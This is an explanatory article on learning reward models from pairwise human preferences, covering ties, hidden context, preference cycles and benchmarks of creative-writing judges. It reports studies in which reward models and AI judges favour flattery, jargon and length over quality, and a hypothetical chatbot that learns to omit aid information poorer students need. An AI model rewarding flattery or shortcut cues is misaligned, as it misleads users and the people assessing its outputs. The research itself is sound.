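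Strength of preference also matters when outcomes are uncertain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) describes a system that must choose between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that usually turns out well but is occasionally catastrophic. Suppose the risky action succeeds nine times in ten and is catastrophic otherwise. If success is worth 1 more than the mediocre result and catastrophe is worth 5 less, the risky action is better on average (0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4). If catastrophe is worth 20 less, the risky action is worse (0.9 − 2 = −1.1). In both cases people prefer success to mediocrity and mediocrity to catastrophe, so their choices between outcomes are the same.

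### Whether either one is any good

A choice between two unpublishable stories is recorded in the same way as a choice between two masterpieces, so the record doesn't show whether either story is good. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, warns that "being 'better' is not always the same as being 'good'".

When a program generates several answers to a hard question, all of them may be bad, but a preference model will still pick one. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, found that the number of unacceptable answers getting through more than doubled as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. Presumably each extra candidate is another chance for the model to overrate a bad answer. They propose letting labellers reject all the answers, which gives the model's scores a fixed zero.

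Chatbot Arena lets voters answer "both are bad" instead of picking a winner. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of chatbots that had not changed. About 17% of the votes were "both are bad". A dataset that recorded only which chatbot won would have had to drop these votes or force the voters to pick one.

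The share of "both are bad" votes also rose over time, by 1.7 percentage points a month for the same pair of unchanged chatbots. In fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, it went from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every one. Among votes that named a winner, the stronger chatbot's share showed no trend in 2024. The evaluator here is a community whose membership changes, but the same rise appeared when the researchers followed individual voters, identified by network address. Harder questions don't seem to explain it either, since controlling for the prompts' language, content and difficulty barely changed the trend. People apparently came to expect more as chatbots in general improved. A model trained only on who won could not have learned that voters found neither chatbot acceptable in nearly a quarter of the later contests.

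### Near-ties and reasons

If the editor must always pick a story, the data will show a preference even when she picks at random. Training then pushes the two stories' scores apart just as it would if she had been certain. Over many pairs the effects of these random picks tend to cancel out, but with 200 pairs many of them won't.

Letting people declare a draw records their doubt but not what the doubt is about. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three sets of Arena votes in which 30–40% were draws. The usual rating systems treat a draw as evidence that two chatbots are equally good and move their ratings closer together. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes, including draws, by a relative 1–3% on average for most of the rating systems tested. Draws were more than a third more likely on questions that another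 AI model had rated as very easy or highly objective, where both chatbots can be right. The gap between the two chatbots' ratings made almost no difference to how likely a draw was.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that ties are more common when two chatbots are closely matched, with a correlation of −0.58 between the tie rate and the winning margin. This conflicts less with the other finding than it seems to, because the correlation compares averages over pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes per pair. Averages can correlate strongly even when closeness has little effect on any single vote. For the editor, a draw might mean that two stories are equally good, or that the assignment was so simple that neither writer could get it wrong.

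The choice also doesn't record her reasons. Suppose that in all her pairs the winning story is both better plotted and longer. A model could explain every choice by plot, length or a mixture of both, and more pairs of the same kind would never settle which is right. Only a pair in which the shorter story has the better plot would help. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that, without the reasons, a scoring model relies on whatever is common among winners. If most of the preferred answers are detailed or polite, the model may reward detail and politeness everywhere, even in answers where the evaluator cared about something else. A short comment from the editor could rule out many explanations at once.

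### Answers to different prompts

Developers usually ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt, just as the editor compares stories within a theme. A model might give her two sea stories scores of 2 and 0, and her two exile stories scores of 3 and 1, so that the best exile story ranks first overall. Adding 2 to both sea stories' scores makes them 4 and 2, which puts the best sea story first instead. The gap between the sea stories is still 2, so the predicted chance of her choice, the training loss and the pairwise accuracy all stay the same.

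Comparisons within themes can't distinguish the two versions, no matter how many are collected. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *PerSPL* that the usual test can't detect the problem either, because held-out pairs also share a prompt. In their example, a model scores two answers to one prompt 101 and 100, and two answers to another prompt 1 and 0. It ranks both pairs correctly, yet the rejected answer to the first prompt scores 99 points more than the preferred answer to the second.

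In practice, the scores are less arbitrary than the mathematics allows. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) had six reward models score about 1,500 answers to 378 prompts. Annotators had separately rated the answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. The 30% of answers that each model scored highest across all prompts had an average rating between 3.20 and 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the model's average score for the other answers to the same prompt, and selected the top 30% again. This didn't change any ranking within a prompt, but the average rating of the selected answers was 0.07 to 0.33 points lower.

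So the original scores contained useful information about which prompts had received better answers, even in the three models that had learned from pairwise comparisons alone. This is probably because one network scores everything. If it has learned to reward clear explanations, a clear answer about tax and a clear answer about gardening will both score well, although nobody compared them. But the training doesn't guarantee that scores are comparable across prompts, and high accuracy on pairs is no evidence that they are. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models with and without information about each prompt's average rating, the larger model was more accurate on pairs within prompts without that information (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers it selected across prompts were 0.12 points worse.

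### Would ratings be better?

Ratings seem to recover several of these losses. A mark out of ten can carry up to 3.3 bits. With it, the editor can mark a story as bad, show roughly how far apart two stories are, and compare a sea story with one about exile.

People use rating scales differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, note that even a thumbs-up can mean different things to different evaluators. According to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), scales differ between people even after careful training, and one person's scale can change from one day to another. Arena's voters show the same problem over a longer period, as they have become more severe. An editor who gave a story 7 in January may give an equally good one 6 in June, and training a model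 on both marks will fit it to a difference in quality that doesn't exist.

Anyone can turn two ratings into a choice by seeing which is higher, but the result can be less accurate than a direct comparison. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) used seven tasks, each done by 100 online workers, some of whom gave numbers while the others compared pairs. In all seven tasks, the direct comparisons took less time and contained fewer errors than comparisons derived from the numbers. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for derived ones. People evidently don't compare two things by first putting a number on each.

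Comparisons had a much smaller advantage over ratings in the task closest to judging quality. When workers judged advertising taglines, a task with no correct answer, those who compared them disagreed with each other 29% of the time, and those who rated them disagreed 31% of the time. Shah and colleagues concluded that comparisons produce better final estimates only if they are sufficiently less noisy than ratings, because each comparison carries less information than a rating. They recommend trying both on a small sample first.

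Ratings don't automatically measure how strongly someone prefers one thing to another. Whitfill and Slocum observe that five points out of five is not five times as good as one point, so they asked labellers for sums of money instead. Because a pound means more to some people than to others, they divided each labeller's sums by how widely those sums varied, which in effect assumes that all the labellers care equally strongly overall. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that in some newer datasets people mark a choice as slight or strong, which keeps the comparison and adds a rough measure of strength.

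### When an order is enough

To pick the best of several answers to one prompt, a model needs only to rank them correctly, as Sun and colleagues argued. Goldberger and Rudi make a similar point about choosing the best few candidates from a large pool. Learning that the whole pool is better than expected doesn't help, because it raises every candidate equally. If the editor is certain to fill ten pages, her comparisons can be enough to choose what goes in them, provided that some are between pieces on different themes.

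Comparisons between two things don't record the minimum quality an evaluator will accept. An editor who would rather leave a page blank than print a weak story has to tell the model how good a story must be, because a score fitted only to comparisons has no such threshold. The same applies to a chatbot that should say it has no good answer when all its candidate answers are poor.

Averages over prompts fail for a different reason, which is that the scores can misstate the size of the gap between two answers. Adding 2 to the score of every answer to one prompt does no harm when two chatbots have both answered it, because both totals rise by the same amount, as Whitfill and Slocum prove. But a chatbot that wins narrowly on two prompts and fails disastrously on a third may come out ahead if the scores make all three gaps look alike. Misstated gaps are also a problem when another model is trained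 on the scores, since many training methods respond to the size of a difference as well as its direction. *GOPO* (2026) warns that the direction may be reliable while the size is often biased, and proposes training on ranks alone. That avoids relying on biased sizes, but ranks don't show which improvements the evaluator would value most.

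## What does the score mean when the evaluator does not follow a single scale?

Training produces a score for every item even when no single scale could explain the evaluator's choices. Suppose the editor has two standards. She judges by plot 60% of the time and ranks three stories, from best to worst, A, B, C. The other 40% of the time she judges by style and ranks them B, C, A. She applies each standard without error, and the record doesn't include which one she used. Over many comparisons, A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time. B always beats C because it ranks higher on both standards.

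The Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce these percentages. In the model, the odds that A beats C equal the odds that A beats B multiplied by the odds that B beats C. So if B always beats C and A often beats B, A should always beat C, but A loses to C 40% of the time.

If each pair appears equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. B scores highest, although A wins most of its comparisons with each of the other two. Training raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's after every comparison, and the scores settle only when these changes cancel out, which happens when each story's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Because all pairs appear equally often, a story with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so the scores rank the stories by total wins. In 300 comparisons, B wins 140 (40 against A and 100 against C), A wins 120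 and C wins 40.

Now remove the B–C pairs. A comes first and the other two stories tie.

| | Editor's actual choices | Model trained on all pairs | Model trained without B–C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| A beats C | 60% | 78% | 60% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% | 50% |

The ranking changes with the number of B–C pairs, although the editor's taste stays the same. With 300 A–B pairs and 300 A–C pairs, A comes first if there are fewer than 100 B–C pairs, and B comes first if there are more. The model trained without B–C pairs fits its training data perfectly, so nothing in those data would reveal the problem.

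B may be the right choice even though the order A, B, C would predict more of her choices across the three pairs (73%) than B, A, C would (67%). A comes last whenever she judges by style, and B never comes last, so an editor who hates bad prose might be happier with B. Her choices don't show whether she is such an editor, because they don't record how strongly she feels.

### The closest single score

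*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explains mathematically why the choice of pairs matters. It starts from the data instead of assuming that true scores exist. A set of comparisons shows how often each pair appeared and what share of those contests each item won. For a pair that never appeared, the data contain no preference, so any prediction comes from the model's assumptions.

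A single score can reproduce those shares only if we can assign each item a positive number so that, for any two items A and B, A's wins over B divided by B's wins over A equals A's number divided by B's. An item's score is the logarithm of its number. No such numbers exist for the editor's three stories.

A single score is guaranteed to work if, for each prompt, the winner and the loser are drawn independently from separate sources. A developer can arrange this by having one program write the good answers and another write the bad ones. An answer's score is then the logarithm of its frequency among winners divided by its frequency among losers. If an answer makes up 3% of the winners and 1% of the losers, its score is log 3, or about 1.1. Pukdee and colleagues warn that a single score may not fit if the good answer is an edited version of the bad one. It may still fit, because data collected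 in other ways can also happen to satisfy the test.

When the test fails, training finds an approximation. For a given pair, let p be the evaluator's actual chance of choosing the first item and m the model's predicted chance. The average loss is then

loss = constant + average of [p log(p/m) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − m))]

The constant reflects the evaluator's own unpredictability, which no score can reduce. The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the prediction m equals p and grows as m moves away from p. The average weights each pair by how often it appeared. Training therefore finds the single score that best approximates the evaluator's choices on that mix of pairs, and a different mix can lead to a different score.

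In the editor's case, a large gap between B and C fits the B–C comparisons best, and a small gap between A and C fits the A–C comparisons best. Scoring B above A improves the fit to both but predicts the A–B comparisons poorly. More comparisons in the same proportions would only reduce the uncertainty in these compromise scores.

To check the result, Pukdee and colleagues generated two artificial datasets with the same closest single-score approximation. A single score could reproduce the first dataset exactly but not the second. After 131,072 comparisons, the model had learned about equally accurate scores from both, but its predicted chances were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the first and 6.6 for the second.

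### Why some comparisons teach more than others

Even when a single score fits the evaluator's judgements, the model has to learn it from a limited number of comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties that make this easier, which they call margin and connectivity.

The margin is the gap between two items' true scores. A model orders two items correctly whenever its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin itself. If one story is 2 points better than another, an error of 1 point doesn't change their order, but the same error could reverse two stories that are only 0.5 points apart.

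Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs can reveal errors that matter on the test items. It is low when two scoring rules rank the test stories differently but predict nearly the same winners in all the training pairs, because the comparisons then give little evidence about which rule is right. If the editor compares stories only within a theme and each story has its own free score, connectivity across the whole collection is zero. It can be higher for a network that scores every story from its text, so connectivity depends on the model as well as on the pairs.

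The proof combines the two. For any chosen gap k, accuracy is at least the share of test pairs whose true gap is k or more, minus a penalty for estimation error. The penalty shrinks as connectivity or the number of comparisons rises. It is proportional to 1/k², so halving k quadruples it.

Pukdee and colleagues tested these ideas on 16 artificial items. In one test, they spaced the true scores evenly, which kept the order but widened the smallest gaps. This raised accuracy considerably when there were few comparisons, and less as more were added. In another test, they varied how good the losing items were. Very easy and very hard opponents both lowered connectivity, and accuracy was poor when connectivity was low. But high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy, and choosing opponents to increase it helped only when the margins were already large.

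They also trained simple scoring models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them all on answers from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback. The test labels came from another reward model, so the evaluator was a program.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity to the test (×10⁻⁴) | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
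| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but higher accuracy than the two datasets with much lower connectivity, which fits the theory. The first two rows fit less well, since PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and similar margins but slightly higher accuracy. Four datasets are too few to show how much each factor contributes. The advice about margins is also hard to act on, because the developer is still trying to learn the true scores.

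### Hidden context and an old voting rule

The model in the opening example has no information about whether the editor was judging by plot or by style. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects the choice but isn't part of the model's input. Examples include the evaluator's mood, her instructions and, when several people supply the choices, who made each one.

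They prove that the Bradley–Terry model ranks items by their average chance of beating the others if data are unlimited, every pair is equally likely to appear and the scores are unrestricted. For the editor's stories, these averages are 70% for B, 60% for A and 20% for C. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate gets one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Fang and colleagues describe Borda counting as a separate ranking method, which needs no model of scores.

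The link to voting is clearest when the evaluator is a panel. If 100 colleagues replace the editor, and 60 always judge by plot and 40 by style, the comparisons yield the same percentages as before and the model again puts B first. A majority of the panel prefers A to B, but B is everyone's first or second choice. Voting theorists have long disagreed about which should win in such cases. A developer who pools the panel's choices and fits the usual formula has adopted Borda's answer, that B should win, perhaps without knowing that it is disputed.

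Panel members can also manipulate the result. If 21 of the 60 plot-lovers falsely report that they prefer C to B, B's average chance of winning falls just below A's, and A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who know how a reward model works have the same incentive to misreport.

In their main example, an imaginary chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to stop mentioning it. Most users are slightly better off, but the minority of poorer students lose information they need to pay for college.

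When hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every item, the learned order still generally matches the order of the items' average value to the evaluators. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover that order from comparisons alone.

Real choices show similar effects. Kattner and Gast (2022), in *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, had almost 200 people compare 20 photographs of faces in all 190 possible pairs. A single scale did not fit the pooled choices. Separate scales for men's and women's choices did fit, although smaller samples also make a poor fit harder to detect. A model of everyone's choices also fit when it included the gender of the face.

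*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) describes an experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time. If these choices followed a single scale, KitKat should have beaten fruit snacks at least 84% of the time, but it did so only 61% of the time. One explanation is that some pairs are harder to compare than others. Another is that some people always want chocolate and others always want fruit, while most people in both groups prefer KitKat to M&M's. In Si's statistical test, differences between people were enough to explain the pattern, both in this experiment and in a second one on how similar images look.

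If people differ, the obvious remedy is to fit a separate model for each person or group. Another option is a mixture model, which assumes several hidden scales and estimates how common each one is, but Fang and colleagues call such models notoriously difficult to analyse.

A third option is to use a model whose output can show when relevant information is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number. They used data from Anthropic, whose annotators had judged half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. The models were not given the criterion used for each pair. In one version, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness pairs, and 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness pairs. When it was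 trained on both, the figure fell to 53%, a sign that important information was missing.

They also compared safe answers with harmful ones that a chatbot had been tricked into giving. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of pairs scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Another version of the new model, which scored each answer by the bottom end of its range, did so 13% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The range helped only because the researchers used its bottom end. When they used its average instead, the new model scored the harmful answer higher 32% of the time.

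### Cycles

An evaluator may also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Any ranking of the three items contradicts at least one preference in this cycle.

A group's preferences can form a cycle even if no member's preferences do. Si gives the classic example from voting theory, in which a third of the group ranks A, B, C, another third ranks B, C, A, and the last third ranks C, A, B. Two thirds of the group then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

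Individuals produce few cycles. In another experiment by Kattner and Gast, 145 people compared 20 abstract paintings in all 190 pairs. The 20 paintings form 1,140 groups of three, and random choices would make about 285 of these cycles. The average person produced 39, or 3.4%. For faces, the average was 53, or 4.7%.

Most of these cycles could be slips. If someone has a firm order but independently picks the wrong item in a share e of comparisons, the share of sets of three that form a cycle is e(1 − e). A slip rate of less than 4% would account for all the cycles among the paintings. When the researchers pooled everyone's choices, the majority preferences broke a simple order in only 2 of the 1,140 sets of three, and the Bradley–Terry model fitted the data well.

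Other human data also show few cycles. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 69 of 76 people made no cycles when choosing between ways of dividing a budget. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes cycles as relatively scarce and suggests they can appear when a test mixes different motives. AI judges that compare two answers together can produce more cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of testable cases for GPT-4o and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

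Singh and Davidov (2026), however, write in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that researchers rarely check whether a single scale fits and that violations are common, though their own data come from basketball, where one team's tactics may suit it against a particular opponent. Their method splits the results into a part that a single scale can explain and a part made of cycles. It can detect cycles only if the compared pairs form closed loops, such as A–B, B–C and C–A. The editor's 200 separate pairs contain no loops, so she can't tell from them whether her preferences are cyclic. She could find out by judging all three pairs within some sets of three stories.

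Developers sometimes remove cycles before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses the Bradley–Terry model as a "smooth surrogate" for preferences that contain some cycles. When a cycle conflicts with a trusted reward model, the paper corrects the labels or gives them less weight. This is sensible if the cycles come from mistakes, but in pooled data it may also erase real differences between groups.

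### Does allowing cycles improve predictions?

A model can represent cycles if it gives each item more than one number. In the simplest version of the general preference model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, story A gets the numbers a₁ and a₂ and story B gets b₁ and b₂. The model replaces the difference between two scores with

a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

and converts the result into a chance with the same logistic curve. Swapping the stories reverses the sign, so the order of presentation has no effect. If every story's second number is 1, the expression becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model again. But if the two numbers place three stories at equal distances around a circle, each story beats the next one with a probability of about 70%, and the last beats the first. Larger versions use more pairs of numbers to represent more complicated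 patterns.

Zhang and colleagues tested their model on artificial cycles. They took existing ratings of chatbot answers on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness, and switched criterion from one pair to the next so that the winners formed a cycle. The new model predicted 100% of these preferences. The Bradley–Terry model predicted 50–63%, but it was bound to do badly because no ranking fits a cycle. The test pairs also contained answers that the models had seen in training, and no person had made the comparisons. The result confirms that the new model can represent cycles, but it doesn't show that evaluators' choices contain enough of them to matter.

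On RewardBench, which uses new questions, the general preference model improved accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% when built on a language model with 2 billion parameters, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with 8 billion parameters. Both gains are for the best of four versions.

The advantage largely disappeared when Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) later compared the models in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. They used RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark in which a model usually has to pick the best of four answers. They also tested a hybrid that adds a cyclic term to the ordinary difference in scores. The difference in scores lets one outstanding answer beat all the others even if the others form a cycle, which the general preference model can't always guarantee.

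| | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General preference model (two versions) | 55.3%, 56.4% | 70.1%, 69.7% |
| Hybrid (two versions) | 57.6%, 57.1% | 71.0%, 70.7% |

The hybrid's lead is small. When Huang and colleagues removed individual design features from it, its average score changed by between −1.1 and +0.6 points, so the larger model's 0.9-point lead could come from details unrelated to cycles. They cite its better results on questions with several correct answers as evidence that it handles complex preferences, but at 8 billion parameters it scored 74.5% against 73.5%, a difference of one question out of 102. Benchmarks that separate right answers from wrong ones are also poorly suited to detecting cycles in taste. A better test would train both kinds of model on one person's choices and compare them on new pairs from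 the same person, including some that form cycles.

The editor's two standards show that the extra freedom may add little. With all three pairs in the training data, a general preference model can match her percentages arbitrarily closely, and so correctly favour A over B. Its accuracy would be 73%, compared with 67% for the Bradley–Terry model, but the single ranking A, B, C also reaches 73%. A model given the standard she was using each time, plot or style, could predict every choice.

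## Do these models learn quality, or easier cues that go with it?

The editor records only her choices, so training gives weight to any feature of the text that helps predict them. If the stories she prefers tend to be longer or contain fewer mistakes, a model can predict her choices well by measuring length or counting mistakes.

Suppose an evaluator always chooses the better-plotted story, which is also the longer one in 80% of her pairs. The network measures length perfectly but identifies the better plot only 75% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to length. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these two features gives length a weight of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and plot a weight of log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. Because length has the larger weight, it decides every pair in which the two disagree. The model is therefore right in 80% of held-out pairs, the same as a program that always picks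 the longer story.

Pairs of equal length would distinguish the model from the word counter. The word counter can only guess on those pairs, so its accuracy falls to 50%, while the model still gets 75% from what it has learned about plot. But when the better-plotted story is shorter, the model gets every pair wrong. We can therefore use pairs matched on a cue to check whether a model has learned anything else, and pairs where the cue favours the worse story to check whether the cue overrides what it learned.

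Testing a model on ordinary held-out pairs can't show whether it has learned quality or easier cues, because those pairs come from the same source as the training pairs and carry the same cues. Standard benchmarks have cues of their own. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches datasets for them. The program found that length and formatting helped to predict the label in parts of RewardBench 2, the benchmark on which Huang and colleagues compared cyclic and single-scale models. Among the safety questions, apologetic refusals predicted the label every time they appeared.

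### Adding one cue at a time

Researchers can also create matched pairs by rewriting an answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five cues this way: extra length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each cue, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to add the cue, then rewrote the results to remove it, so that both versions carried traces of machine rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and their majority verdict was the standard.

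The researchers compared these verdicts with the choices of four scoring models and three general language models acting as judges. The models preferred the version with the added cue more than 60% of the time and disagreed with the human majority in about 39% of cases. The scoring models disagreed with it most often on jargon and vagueness, in over 50% of cases. The language models chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

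Lists gave a different result. The models chose the answer with a list 89.5% of the time, but the scoring models disagreed with people in only about 15% of cases, because people usually liked the lists too. A preference for a cue is a mistake only if the evaluator doesn't share it. If the editor enjoys long stories, length is part of her standard, and a model that ignored it would be wrong.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 pairs from the dataset on which all four scoring models had trained. When only one of two answers contained a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. On its own, that imbalance would give jargon a weight of only log(0.544/0.456), or 0.18, but even a weight this small can explain a strong bias in the test, because nothing else differs in a perfectly matched pair and jargon decides the choice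 every time. The test is therefore better at showing which way a model leans than how strongly. Jargon would change far fewer verdicts between ordinary answers, which differ in many ways.

### Stories matched for correctness and length

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the matching idea to creative writing. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese, covering eight genres from poetry to advertising copy. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed the roughly 15% with serious errors of grammar, fact or instruction-following. The evaluator was a panel of 11 trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, who scored each text from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least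 one point, and the lengths were not too far apart.

The paper's summary gives averages of 52.7% for scoring models and 53.9% for language models acting as judges without special training. The 81.8% it gives for reward models that reason in writing before they decide is the best result of a single model in a single language.

| Kind of model | Number tested | Average over both languages | Lowest and highest result in one language |
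|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring models | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8%, 62.6% |
| Untrained language-model judges | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0%, 68.7% |
| Reasoning reward models | 3 | 64.6% | 50.3%, 81.8% |

The model that scored 81.8% in English scored 73.3% in Chinese, still far ahead of the rest. The other two reasoning models, from the same family, scored between 50.3% and 62.6%, and one ordinary scoring model matched the better of them in English. Ying and colleagues suggest that judging subjective quality may require written reasoning. Their results for general language models don't support this. Reasoning ability had almost no correlation with accuracy, and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1% in English. The successful model's lead could come from something else, such as its training data.

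The average for scoring models is also questionable. One of the four was built to grade mathematics, and its English results match those of a much larger, unrelated model to the decimal in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

Accuracy varied widely between genres, and the paper treats this as evidence that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb. Some of the variation is probably chance. The most striking scores, 18.2% and 81.8% on Chinese poetry, match 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11, and the other Chinese poetry scores also fit a set of about 11 pairs. A model that guessed would get 2 or fewer right, or 9 or more, about 7% of the time, so a table with this many entries should contain a few such scores. Chance is a less likely explanation for the results on English scriptwriting, where 13 of the 14 language-model judges scored below 50%, some below 20%. The judges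 all read the same small set of pairs, but if they had been guessing independently, about half would have scored above 50%. They probably shared a cue that favoured the texts the annotators rejected.

The preferred and rejected texts were only loosely matched for length. In English, the preferred texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians, 962 and 792, are closer. Favouring longer texts should therefore have helped a model somewhat, and some of the 81.8% may come from length. Since length was still a usable cue, matching for it probably doesn't explain why the scoring models fell to near 50%. The removal of errors is a more likely cause, and is the paper's preferred explanation, because models that had learned to spot wrong answers could no longer use that ability.

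Newer language models don't do much better. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested judges including GPT-5.2, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 on 263 of these pairs. Accuracy, averaged over both orders of presentation, ranged from 51% to 64%. Written criteria made little difference for most judges. Many verdicts also depended on which text came first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 58%, but reversing the order reversed its preference in 62% of pairs. These figures imply that it was right in both orders on about 27% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. On the pairs where its preference stayed the same, it was right about 72% of the time, so it had learned something relevant, but its position bias usually overrode it.

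### Training on readers' votes

None of those models had trained on the annotators' choices. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested models that had trained on their evaluator's choices. The evaluator was the community of readers on a Reddit forum where people post stories written to a shared prompt and others vote for the ones they like. Each pair contains two stories written to the same prompt, and the one with more votes is the winner.

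Votes reflect more than a story's quality. A story posted early has more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the later story had won. They also required at least ten votes for each story and a clear gap between the two totals. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until the winner was shorter as often as it was longer, and by similar amounts. This left 43,827 pairs from before 2023 for training and 2,480 newer pairs for testing. Always picking the longer story would score about 50% on the test.

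A trained scoring model reached 78% accuracy, as did a model trained to read both stories and name the winner without giving reasons. The best judge without this training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%. Teaching the second model to write out reasons first, using examples from GPT-4.1, lowered its accuracy to 72%. The best result on WritingPreferenceBench seemed to show the opposite, so together the two benchmarks give no general reason to expect written reasoning to help with taste.

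Balancing the pairs mattered more than having more of them. The researchers trained a small scoring model on 1.03 million pairs not balanced for length, more than 20 times as many as in the final set. Its accuracy on the balanced test levelled off at 70%, and it picked the longer story in most pairs. With 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to posting time, accuracy levelled off at 65%.

So the 78% doesn't come from length, but it could still come from other cues that appeal to this community. To find out what voters preferred, Fein and colleagues fitted a simple model to 32 automatically discovered features of the text, and it predicted 61% of the test choices. Winning stories more often contained a character's inner thoughts, witty dialogue or jokes about storytelling itself, while losing stories more often had long explanations of an imaginary world. These preferences concern recognisable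 literary qualities, but they are also the tastes of one forum, where readers come across stories while scrolling. An editor who loves slow, elaborate fantasy would disagree with several of them.

Results on other material suggest that much of what the model learned is specific to that forum. The researchers had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then compared the stories that their scoring model ranked best and worst. Crowd workers preferred the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time, even though these pairs had the largest gaps in the model's scores. On five existing tests of writing quality, most of them built from AI-written or edited text, the model scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the other four. These tests change both the writers and the evaluators, so they can't show which change lowered the model's performance.

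### Four stories at a time

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) includes StoryRMB, a benchmark of 1,133 sets of four stories in which a model must pick the best story in each set. The best existing model, GPT-4o, was right 66.3% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. If the three losing stories are about equally good, the Bradley–Terry formula for four items makes 66.3% equivalent to roughly 86% on pairs, compared with the 73% on LitBench.

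The labels come from three procedures. In 394 sets, four language models voted on the order and people then checked it. If the person checking couldn't decide, the language models' order stood. In 230 sets where the language models disagreed strongly, people ranked the stories themselves. The other 509 sets each had one story by a human writer and three by language models. The researchers assumed the human story was the best, asked annotators only to confirm this, and dropped the sets where the annotators were unsure.

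This leaves authorship as a large uncontrolled cue. A program that could only recognise human writing would get all 509 of those sets right and, by guessing, a quarter of the rest, or 59% overall. Most existing reward models seem to have learned to favour machine writing instead. They did much worse when the right answer was human-written, and four of the eight scoring models fell below the 25% expected from guessing.

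Authorship also caused problems in training. Xia and colleagues first trained a reward model on pairs in which a human-written story beat an AI-written one. It scored under 30% on StoryRMB, and they suspect it had relied on "superficial linguistic shortcuts". The shortcut must have been narrower than human authorship, since always choosing the human-written story would have scored 59%. Perhaps the model had learned the formatting of one website, or phrases common in one language model's output.

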